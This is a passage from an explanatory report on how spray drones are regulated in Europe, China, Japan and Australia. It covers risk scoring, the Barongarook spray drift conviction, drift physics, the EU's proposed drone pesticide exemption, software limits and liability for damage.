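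The containment rules cover some shared faults, because they include failures in outside systems that support the flight. If a broken base station could send all three drones out of the field, the operator would fail the test. But typing the wrong position into a base station is an error, and EASA's glossary states that errors "may cause failures but are not considered failures". The wrong settings at Orlando were also errors in this sense. Operators are supposed to prevent such errors through procedures and training, but at SAIL II they don't have to show that the drone can recover from a human mistake.

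The method also leaves out collisions between drones, which EASA says a future revision will address. For now, operators are expected to have their own plan for keeping their drones apart.

There is no fixed limit on the number of drones per pilot. Applicants state the ratio on the application form, which gives the examples of one pilot for five drones and a pool of three pilots for ten. The number must not exceed the limit that the drone's designer gives in the flight manual. A pool also needs clear rules about who is in command during each phase of the flight.

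This is more flexible than the FAA's standard limit of three heavy spray drones, but it depends heavily on the designer's judgement. At SAIL II, the designer need only provide low-robustness evidence that the controls suit human pilots. An authority could ask for the test suggested for the Hylio exemption, in which pilots lose the satellite signal to every drone at once.

### What the score leaves out

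The target covers only deaths among outsiders, so a serious injury like the Orlando boy's doesn't count toward it. EASA gives no guidance on when an injury is severe enough to be treated as a death.

Harm to animals, such as killing a fawn or stampeding a herd, doesn't affect the SAIL score. In the application form, however, the operator declares that its pilots will plan flights to limit noise and other nuisance to people and animals.

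Property is also outside the score. Possible damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate assessment with the organisation responsible for it, such as the network company for a power line. Authorities may consider environmental damage and financial loss when deciding on an application, but EASA provides no scale for them. Two otherwise identical flights get the same score even if one drone carries water and the other a concentrated insecticide.

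### Criticism and replies

A flight termination system might malfunction and bring down a drone that was flying normally, so a rule that pushed operators to install one could cause some crashes as well as prevent others. SORA 2.5 partly addresses this concern. In slides on the draft, EASA (2023) described it as fully compatible with version 2.0 except for containment, where the requirement was lower. Under the final rules, operators can meet the medium containment requirement without an independent termination system. They can instead use a second control system that lands the drone within the buffer, or a tether, although a tether is impractical for spraying a field.

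Authorities may also interpret the method differently. EASA says the new version leaves less room for interpretation and should make decisions more consistent across Europe. But the new version still lets authorities choose the population maps, raise the air score and accept other safeguards, so two neighbouring countries could give the same farm different scores.

### China: a category for farm drones

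China has more than 300,000 farm drones, according to the state television figure in the first section. One official assessing one drone per working day would need more than 1,300 years to assess them all. China instead exempts ordinary farm flights from much of the permission process.

The Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, in force since January 2024, define an agricultural drone as one that flies no higher than 30 m, no faster than 50 km/h (14 m/s) and no more than 2 km from its operator. It must also be able to stay within its airspace and report its position, and a person must be able to take over at any time.

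If such a drone weighs no more than 150 kg at take-off and works over farmland in airspace open to drones, its operator needs no operating certificate and normally doesn't have to apply for each flight. The pilot needs no aviation licence either. Instead, the manufacturer trains and tests the pilot on a syllabus set by the aviation and agriculture authorities, then issues the pilot a certificate.

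China has stricter rules than Europe for the drone itself. Drones above 25 kg need airworthiness approval there, while a European operator at SAIL II can use a drone whose design no authority has examined. Checking a design once for thousands of drones is efficient, as long as owners maintain them and don't alter them. The weak point is training, because a company that wants to sell drones has little reason to fail the customers it trains.

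The regulations also require an application for "swarm flight", even where a single farm drone would be exempt. Unlike the SORA score, this rule accounts for the new kind of risk that several drones can add. It is less clear whether two sprayers working separate rows under one pilot count as a swarm.

### Japan: approval for each operator

Japan treats spraying pesticide as both carrying dangerous goods and dropping objects from the air. Under the Civil Aeronautics Act, each requires the transport ministry's approval. An approval usually lasts up to a year and can cover many fields. Operators with a national pilot's licence and a certified drone can make some other flights without approval, but they still need it for spraying.

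The ministry's standard criteria include ten hours of flying experience and practice in releasing a load. Drones of 25 kg or more must meet extra design standards, and flights above 150 m need separate permission. Operators must keep outsiders from entering the area beneath the drone, for example with signs or an assistant.

| | Europe | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a heavy sprayer | Usually individual, based on a score | No operating certificate for ordinary farm work | Approval for the operator, often for a year |
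| Main height limit | Set in the authorisation | 30 m | 150 m without separate permission |
| Pilot | Training that matches the SAIL | Manufacturer's course and test | At least ten hours' experience |
| Aircraft above 25 kg | Depends on the SAIL | Airworthiness approval | Extra design standards |

Japan's approach, like SAIL II in Europe, relies on operators to describe themselves accurately. At Minamisoma, the approval required ten hours of experience, but the pilot had about four, and this was discovered only after the drone had injured his assistant.

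## Spray drift: when a working drone damages a neighbour's land

In May 2024 a drone company sprayed a property at Barongarook, in the Australian state of Victoria, and the grass along a neighbour's boundary fence soon turned yellow. The spray damaged about 4 hectares, which cost around A$26,000 in re-sowing, hay, seed, fertiliser and lost income. Nearly two years after the spraying, Colac Magistrates' Court convicted the company and fined it A$15,000, according to Grain Central's *Vic court fines operator $15,000 for drone spray drift* (2026), which reprints a state government statement.

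### A conviction without a malfunction

An incident report listed five causes: wind speed, release height, droplet size, manual flight and "holdfast rate", which may refer to an additive that reduces drift. None of these is a fault in the drone. An assessor who checked only the motors, battery and geofence could have approved the flight.

The government's statement does not name the chemical or give the wind speed, the drone's height or the distance the spray travelled. The yellow grass and the re-sowing suggest the chemical was a herbicide. If the 4 damaged hectares ran along 400 m of fence (an illustrative figure), the damage would extend 100 m from the fence.

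The statement doesn't cite a section of the law either, but its wording matches section 40 of Victoria's *Agricultural and Veterinary Chemicals (Control of Use) Act 1992*, which forbids spraying that "injuriously affects" plants or stock outside the target area. As worded, causing this damage is an offence even if the drone worked properly and the wind was within limits. An operator has a defence if the plants had no economic value, but that would be hard to argue about a neighbour's pasture.

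The maximum penalty for a company is 400 penalty units, or about A$77,000 at the rate in force in May 2024. The magistrate, Gerard Bryant, said the high maximum showed how seriously the legislature regards such breaches, according to the Camperdown Chronicle's *Fine for drone operator* (2026). The fine was about a fifth of the maximum for one offence and less than the neighbour's loss.

Bryant also said that operators must watch the wind very closely and account for complex terrain when they measure it. A wind meter in a sheltered hollow can show a legal wind speed while the drone is spraying on a windy ridge.

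### How droplets cross a fence

A droplet drifts for as long as it takes to fall, so a rough estimate is:

**drift distance = wind speed × release height / fall speed**

Large droplets fall much faster than small ones. The table compares a tractor's spray boom, half a metre above the crop, with a drone:

| Droplet diameter | Fall speed | Boom at 0.5 m, wind 20 km/h | Drone at 3 m, wind 13 km/h | Drone at 3 m, wind 20 km/h | Drone at 6 m, wind 20 km/h |
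|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0.27 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 62 m | 123 m |
| 0.2 mm | 0.72 m/s | 4 m | 15 m | 23 m | 46 m |
| 0.4 mm | 1.62 m/s | 2 m | 7 m | 10 m | 21 m |

These distances are useful for comparison but not for setting a safe limit. They leave out turbulence, airflow from the rotors, and evaporation, which shrinks droplets and slows their fall. Nozzles also produce droplets of different sizes. A 0.1 mm droplet holds one sixty-fourth as much liquid as a 0.4 mm one, so the droplets that travel furthest may carry a small share of the chemical, but even a small share of a herbicide can harm a sensitive crop.

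A drone's tank is small, so crews have a reason to use less water per hectare and smaller droplets. If a crew halves both the water and the droplet diameter, the spray covers the same leaf area with fewer refills, but it drifts more than twice as far.

**Rotor downwash.** A drone stays up by pushing air down. For a 75 kg sprayer with four rotors 1.4 m across, the standard formula for a hovering rotor gives a downward air speed of about 7 m/s at the blades, many times the fall speed of a fine droplet. Close to the crop, this air drives the spray into the leaves and reduces drift. But it spreads sideways when it hits the ground, and air curling upwards around the blade tips can lift droplets. When the drone flies faster, the downwash trails behind it, and when it flies higher, the downwash weakens before it reaches the crop. The downwash also weakens as the tank empties, to about 5.5 m/s once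 the drone has sprayed 30 kg of liquid, so the same settings can give different drift at the start and end of a tank.

On a sunny day, warm air rises from the ground and dilutes fine droplets. In a temperature inversion, the air near the ground is colder than the air above it, so the two layers hardly mix. Spray trapped in the lower layer can travel long distances, particularly where cold air drains downhill, according to Agriculture Victoria's *A guide to using agricultural chemicals in Victoria* (2022). In its standard label wording, Australia's pesticide regulator, APVMA (2023), forbids spraying in hazardous inversions and says they exist most evenings from one to two hours before sunset until one to two hours after sunrise.

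Flying at dawn therefore helps operators avoid walkers, but conditions are often bad for spraying. Under SORA, a European operator can lower the ground-risk score by flying when few people are about, but the score doesn't include drift. The FAA lets heavy drones spray at night, whereas Victoria allows drone spraying only between sunrise and sunset. Inversions are still common in the first and last hour or two of Victoria's permitted period.

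Some chemicals also evaporate after spraying and leave the field as vapour. Business Queensland's *Off-target spray drift issues* distinguishes this vapour drift from droplet drift. Changing the drone's settings cannot stop vapour drift once the chemical is on the crop.

Three drones that split a field may release no more spray in total than one drone treating all of it, but they release it faster. If each drone sprays 5 litres a minute and the pilot takes 30 seconds to notice that the wind has risen, one drone releases 2.5 litres in that time and three release 7.5. If all three rely on one badly placed weather station that misses the change, they will all keep spraying, just as the Docklands drones all met the same wind.

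Drones that work close together may also disturb each other's spray. Where the air pushed down by two drones meets at the ground, some of it turns upwards and could carry fine droplets with it. Keeping the drones tens of metres apart should reduce this effect.

### Between a tractor and a plane

An OECD working group reviewed the data on drone spraying. Drones may produce more drift than ground sprayers but less than crewed aircraft, according to a summary by APVMA, a member of the group. The reviewers added that the amount depends heavily on the equipment and settings. Daniel Bode of Agriculture Victoria, the state's regulator, gave the same ranking after the Barongarook case and said that the comparison with ground sprayers came from modelling.

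Release height probably explains much of the difference in drift between drones and tractors, but less of the difference between drones and planes, because a crop-dusting plane can also spray from 3 m. The plane's spray meets air at about 64 m/s, which breaks the droplets into smaller ones, and the wings leave strong swirls of air behind them.

The reviewers also called for standard methods of measuring drift. Without them, two accurate trials can give different results, and a supplier could truthfully quote either. In the table above, 0.4 mm droplets from a drone at 3 m in the lighter wind travel 7 m, while 0.1 mm droplets from 6 m in the stronger wind travel 123 m.

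The group plans to produce drift curves, which show how much spray lands at each distance for standard settings. Authorities could then base buffer zones on drone data instead of using the zones set for crewed aircraft.

### Permission to release a chemical

In Australia, a farmer who flies one drone over their own land needs no authorisation from the aviation authority to spray, according to Flight Safety Australia, but state chemical laws still apply.

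Victoria requires one licence for the operator and another for the pilot, who must have trained in the use of farm chemicals. Applicants must disclose any convictions under the chemical laws from the previous ten years, according to Agriculture Victoria's *Licences for drone or remotely piloted aircraft spraying of agricultural chemicals*. The Barongarook company will therefore have to declare its conviction whenever it applies for a licence over the next decade, which may matter more to it than the fine.

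The licences also require nozzles to sit inside the circle that the propeller tips trace, presumably to keep spray out of the rising air near the tips, and the drone must be able to shut off its pump and nozzles. One pilot may spray with up to five drones if the aviation authority approves. Victoria bans "autonomous" operation, which it defines as a flight in which the pilot cannot intervene, so a drone may still follow a programmed route.

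**Labels.** Every pesticide has an approved label with binding directions for its use. Countries differ on whether an ordinary label covers drones. In Australia, the APVMA counts a drone as an aircraft, so operators must follow the label's directions for aerial spraying, including its buffer zones, water volumes and release height. In Victoria, they may also follow the directions for spot spraying. Farmers can therefore apply many existing products by drone, and if spray from drones does drift less than spray from planes, the buffer zones are wider than necessary.

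Canada requires pesticides to be specifically approved for application by drone. In June 2025, none was registered for drone use on growing crops, according to CropLife Canada's *Drone Use for Pesticide Application in Canada* (2025). Even a farmer with a licensed pilot and a reliable drone could not legally use it to spray pesticide on a growing wheat crop.

APVMA's standard label wording allows spraying in winds between 3 and 20 km/h. If a label gives no range, Victoria requires winds above 3 and below 13 km/h. The lower limit exists because nearly still air often means an inversion. The pilot must have wind information from the target area immediately before and during spraying. Agriculture Victoria's *Drone or remotely piloted aircraft spraying* lists the accepted sources: smoke from the ground or the aircraft, a windsock, an automatic weather station, or someone on the ground with a wind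 meter and a radio.

**Buffer zones.** A buffer zone is a strip the operator leaves unsprayed to protect something downwind, such as a stream or a vineyard. Agriculture Victoria's *Spray drift restraints and buffer zones* explains that product labels specify mandatory buffers when the risk assessment shows that drift would do harm. In a square 16-hectare field, a 50 m buffer along one side takes up 2 hectares. If the wind blows diagonally towards sensitive land on two adjacent sides, buffers along both take up 3.75 hectares, almost a quarter of the field.

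Before aerial spraying within 200 m of a school, hospital, aged care home or children's service, the occupier of the land must make every reasonable effort to tell whoever is in charge of the facility, at least 12 hours ahead, what product will be sprayed, where, when and for how long. Agriculture Victoria's *Aerial spraying of agricultural chemicals*, a 2022 guide written mainly for crewed aircraft, also advises talking to all neighbours. Talking to the neighbour at Barongarook might have revealed where their stock was grazing, but it would not have kept the spray off the grass.

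**Livestock, water and bees.** Victoria has a separate offence for spraying that contaminates stock or is likely to contaminate produce outside the target area, even if the plants look healthy. Other agencies investigate drift that affects water or human health. Labels for insecticides that harm bees often forbid spraying a flowering crop while bees are foraging. This favours spraying in the evening, but inversions form then and Victoria's sunset limit is near, so a warm day may have no suitable hour.

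### Europe's ban and the proposed exemption

A 2009 European Union directive bans spraying pesticides from aircraft, including drones. National authorities can grant individual exemptions where there is no practical alternative on the ground, or where aerial spraying has clear advantages for health and the environment. Steep vineyards are typical candidates. An operator with a good SORA score still needs an exemption to spray pesticides.

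On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader exemption. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it would work in three steps:

1. The Commission lists types of drone suitable for spraying, after consulting member states and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).
2. A member state grants a general exemption for those types, so operators no longer have to apply for individual exemptions from the ban.
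3. Operators use only products that regulators have explicitly authorised for application by drone.

The existing rules on training, equipment inspection and flight permission would still apply.

The Commission argues that drones can target pesticides better and "may present a lower risk to the operator and environment" than ground equipment in some situations. It also cites paperwork, since its 2022 evaluation found that individual exemptions were the directive's most significant administrative burden. In December 2024, member states made a similar case in a paper for their farm ministers in the Council of the EU. They wrote that drones could combine monitoring, data analysis and decisions, and called for attention to the factors that might limit safe use.

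These arguments are consistent with the OECD group's finding on drift, because a drone can lose a larger share of its spray than a tractor and still lose less in total. Spot spraying saved 41 to 45 per cent in the Texas rice trial. With that saving, the drone would cause less drift than a ground sprayer treating the whole plot only if the share it lost was less than about 1.7 to 1.8 times the ground sprayer's. Ground sprayers can treat spots too, as the camera-guided vehicle in Montana did, and a drone that sprays a whole field saves little or nothing. The advantage for workers is clearer on slopes where they would otherwise walk through the vines with a tank on their back.

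The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in May 2026. It supports the new exemption and keeps the old one for special cases, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees position to simplify and strengthen food and feed safety requirements*. It also wants EFSA's guidance to cover drone types and their conditions of use as well as the chemicals. For low-risk products, member states could replace approval of a spraying plan with advance notification.

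The drone exemption is the least controversial part of the pesticide package, according to *Brussels gives drones a new mission* (Jochecová, 2026). Opponents mostly attack the package as a whole. WWF complained that the Commission "only has ears for the pesticides lobby" (EUbusiness, *Food and feed omnibus gives pesticides free pass*). Friends of the Earth Europe accused member states of choosing to "weaken safeguards against pesticides" and said more than 500 scientists and doctors had asked for a pause until a proper impact assessment was done (*Pesticide omnibus*, 2026).

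The request for an impact assessment is also relevant to drones. The Commission did not carry out a full one, saying that the changes are highly technical and have no viable alternatives. It relied partly on an assessment done between 2020 and 2022 for an earlier proposal that it withdrew in 2024. The exemption's effect on drift will depend largely on the drone list and EFSA's guidance, neither of which exists yet.

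At the end of September 2026, member states agreed their position on other parts of the package but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Until the two sides agree on a text and it becomes law, the ban and its individual exemptions remain in force.

### Limits that software can enforce

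A spray drone already knows its position, height and speed, so its software could enforce several of these limits:

| Limit | What the software needs | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer zone | An accurate map, the drone's position and the wind direction | The map omits a new vineyard |
| Wind speed | Live readings from the place being sprayed | The weather station stands in a sheltered spot |
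| Release height | Height above the crop, from radar | The pilot can override the limit |
| Droplet size | Control of the spray disc's speed, or a record of the nozzle | Someone fits a different nozzle |
| No inversion | Air temperature at two heights | The sensors are too close together to show a difference |
| Approved product | The name of the chemical in the tank | The crew enters the wrong name |

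Buffers are the drift control best suited to software, because when the wind turns, a program can move the buffer to another side of the field before the next pass. AFDJ's *Spray drift management tool gives operators full control* describes an Australian tool that recalculates buffer zones under a permit from the regulator. To apply the new buffer automatically, the drone would close its valves at the buffer's edge. At 7 m/s, a valve that takes half a second to close leaves spray 3.5 m past the edge, so the software has to start closing it early. A 5 m error in the base station's position, as in the example after Orlando, would move the whole buffer.

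A wind cut-off is harder to set. Suppose the limit is 13 km/h, the average wind is 12 km/h and gusts reach 18 km/h. If the software uses the average, the drone sprays through every gust. If it stops at each reading above the limit, the drone leaves gaps in the field and has to return to fill them. Either way, droplets already in the air can still drift, because a 0.2 mm droplet released at 3 m takes about four seconds to land. One compromise is to use the average in the middle of the field and individual gusts near the boundary.

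A drone's ordinary wind warning is no substitute for checking the legal wind limits for spraying, because a sprayer may still be easy to control in wind well outside the legal range for its chemical. The small Docklands show drones, for example, could fly in winds of up to 8 m/s, more than twice Victoria's default spraying limit of 13 km/h (3.6 m/s).

The cut-off should also stop the pump in both manual and automatic flight. At Barongarook the pilot flew manually, so limits built only into an automatic route would have had no effect. If the wind signal fails, the safest response is to stop spraying, because an interrupted pass only delays the work. Operators would need to test the cut-off after each software update, since the update that left a drone spraying all the way home had disabled a similar shut-off.

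### Who answers for the damage

In Victoria, the pilot is legally responsible for ensuring that drift does not harm plants or stock outside the target area, even if the cut-off fails. The operating company can also face prosecution, as happened at Barongarook. Land managers may be liable for the pilot's offence if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it, and they commit an offence themselves if they supply a misleading map that leads to such an offence.

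Agriculture Victoria's guidance gives the drone's manufacturer no comparable duty. An operator could sue the manufacturer for its losses, but would have to show that the software caused the drift, which would be difficult when the incident report lists five causes. Putting the duty on the pilot gives someone at the site a reason to stop spraying, but it is a heavy burden for a person who is flying five drones and cannot inspect their code.

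In the United States, the proposed Part 108 rule could make it less clear who is responsible. States generally license individual pesticide applicators, whereas the rule would make the company responsible for training its staff. Jones asks how a state board could verify the "certified applicator" when one supervisor oversees several pilots or a fleet, and who would hold ultimate responsibility. States could settle this by requiring companies to name one licensed person for each spraying job.

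A fine doesn't normally compensate the neighbour, who may have to bring a separate claim. In Victoria, Butler Market Gardens sued a neighbour over spray damage to its spring onions, and the court found that the spray had substantially and unreasonably interfered with Butler's use of its land (Mondaq's *Spray drift could prove costly for farmers*). A successful claim is worth little if the operator can't pay. Western Australia therefore requires owners of aircraft modified for spraying to insure against drift damage (Mondaq's *Drifting away how do our laws address the impacts of pesticide drift*). The fine for not insuring is only A$2,000, less than a tenth of the loss at Barongarook. In New Zealand, FAR's *Sprayers 101 workshops drone booklet* (2026) advises farmers to ask a drone contractor about insurance, flight height and speed before hiring one.

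The neighbour also has to show where the spray came from. Damage may not appear for days, and by then several farms may have sprayed. Drift that kills insects may leave no yellow grass. In Victoria, users must record each application within 48 hours and keep the record for two years. The Barongarook case took almost that long to reach a conviction. A drone's log could provide better evidence if it included the pump's status and the wind reading alongside the position and height, and if the operator had to keep it until any claim was settled.
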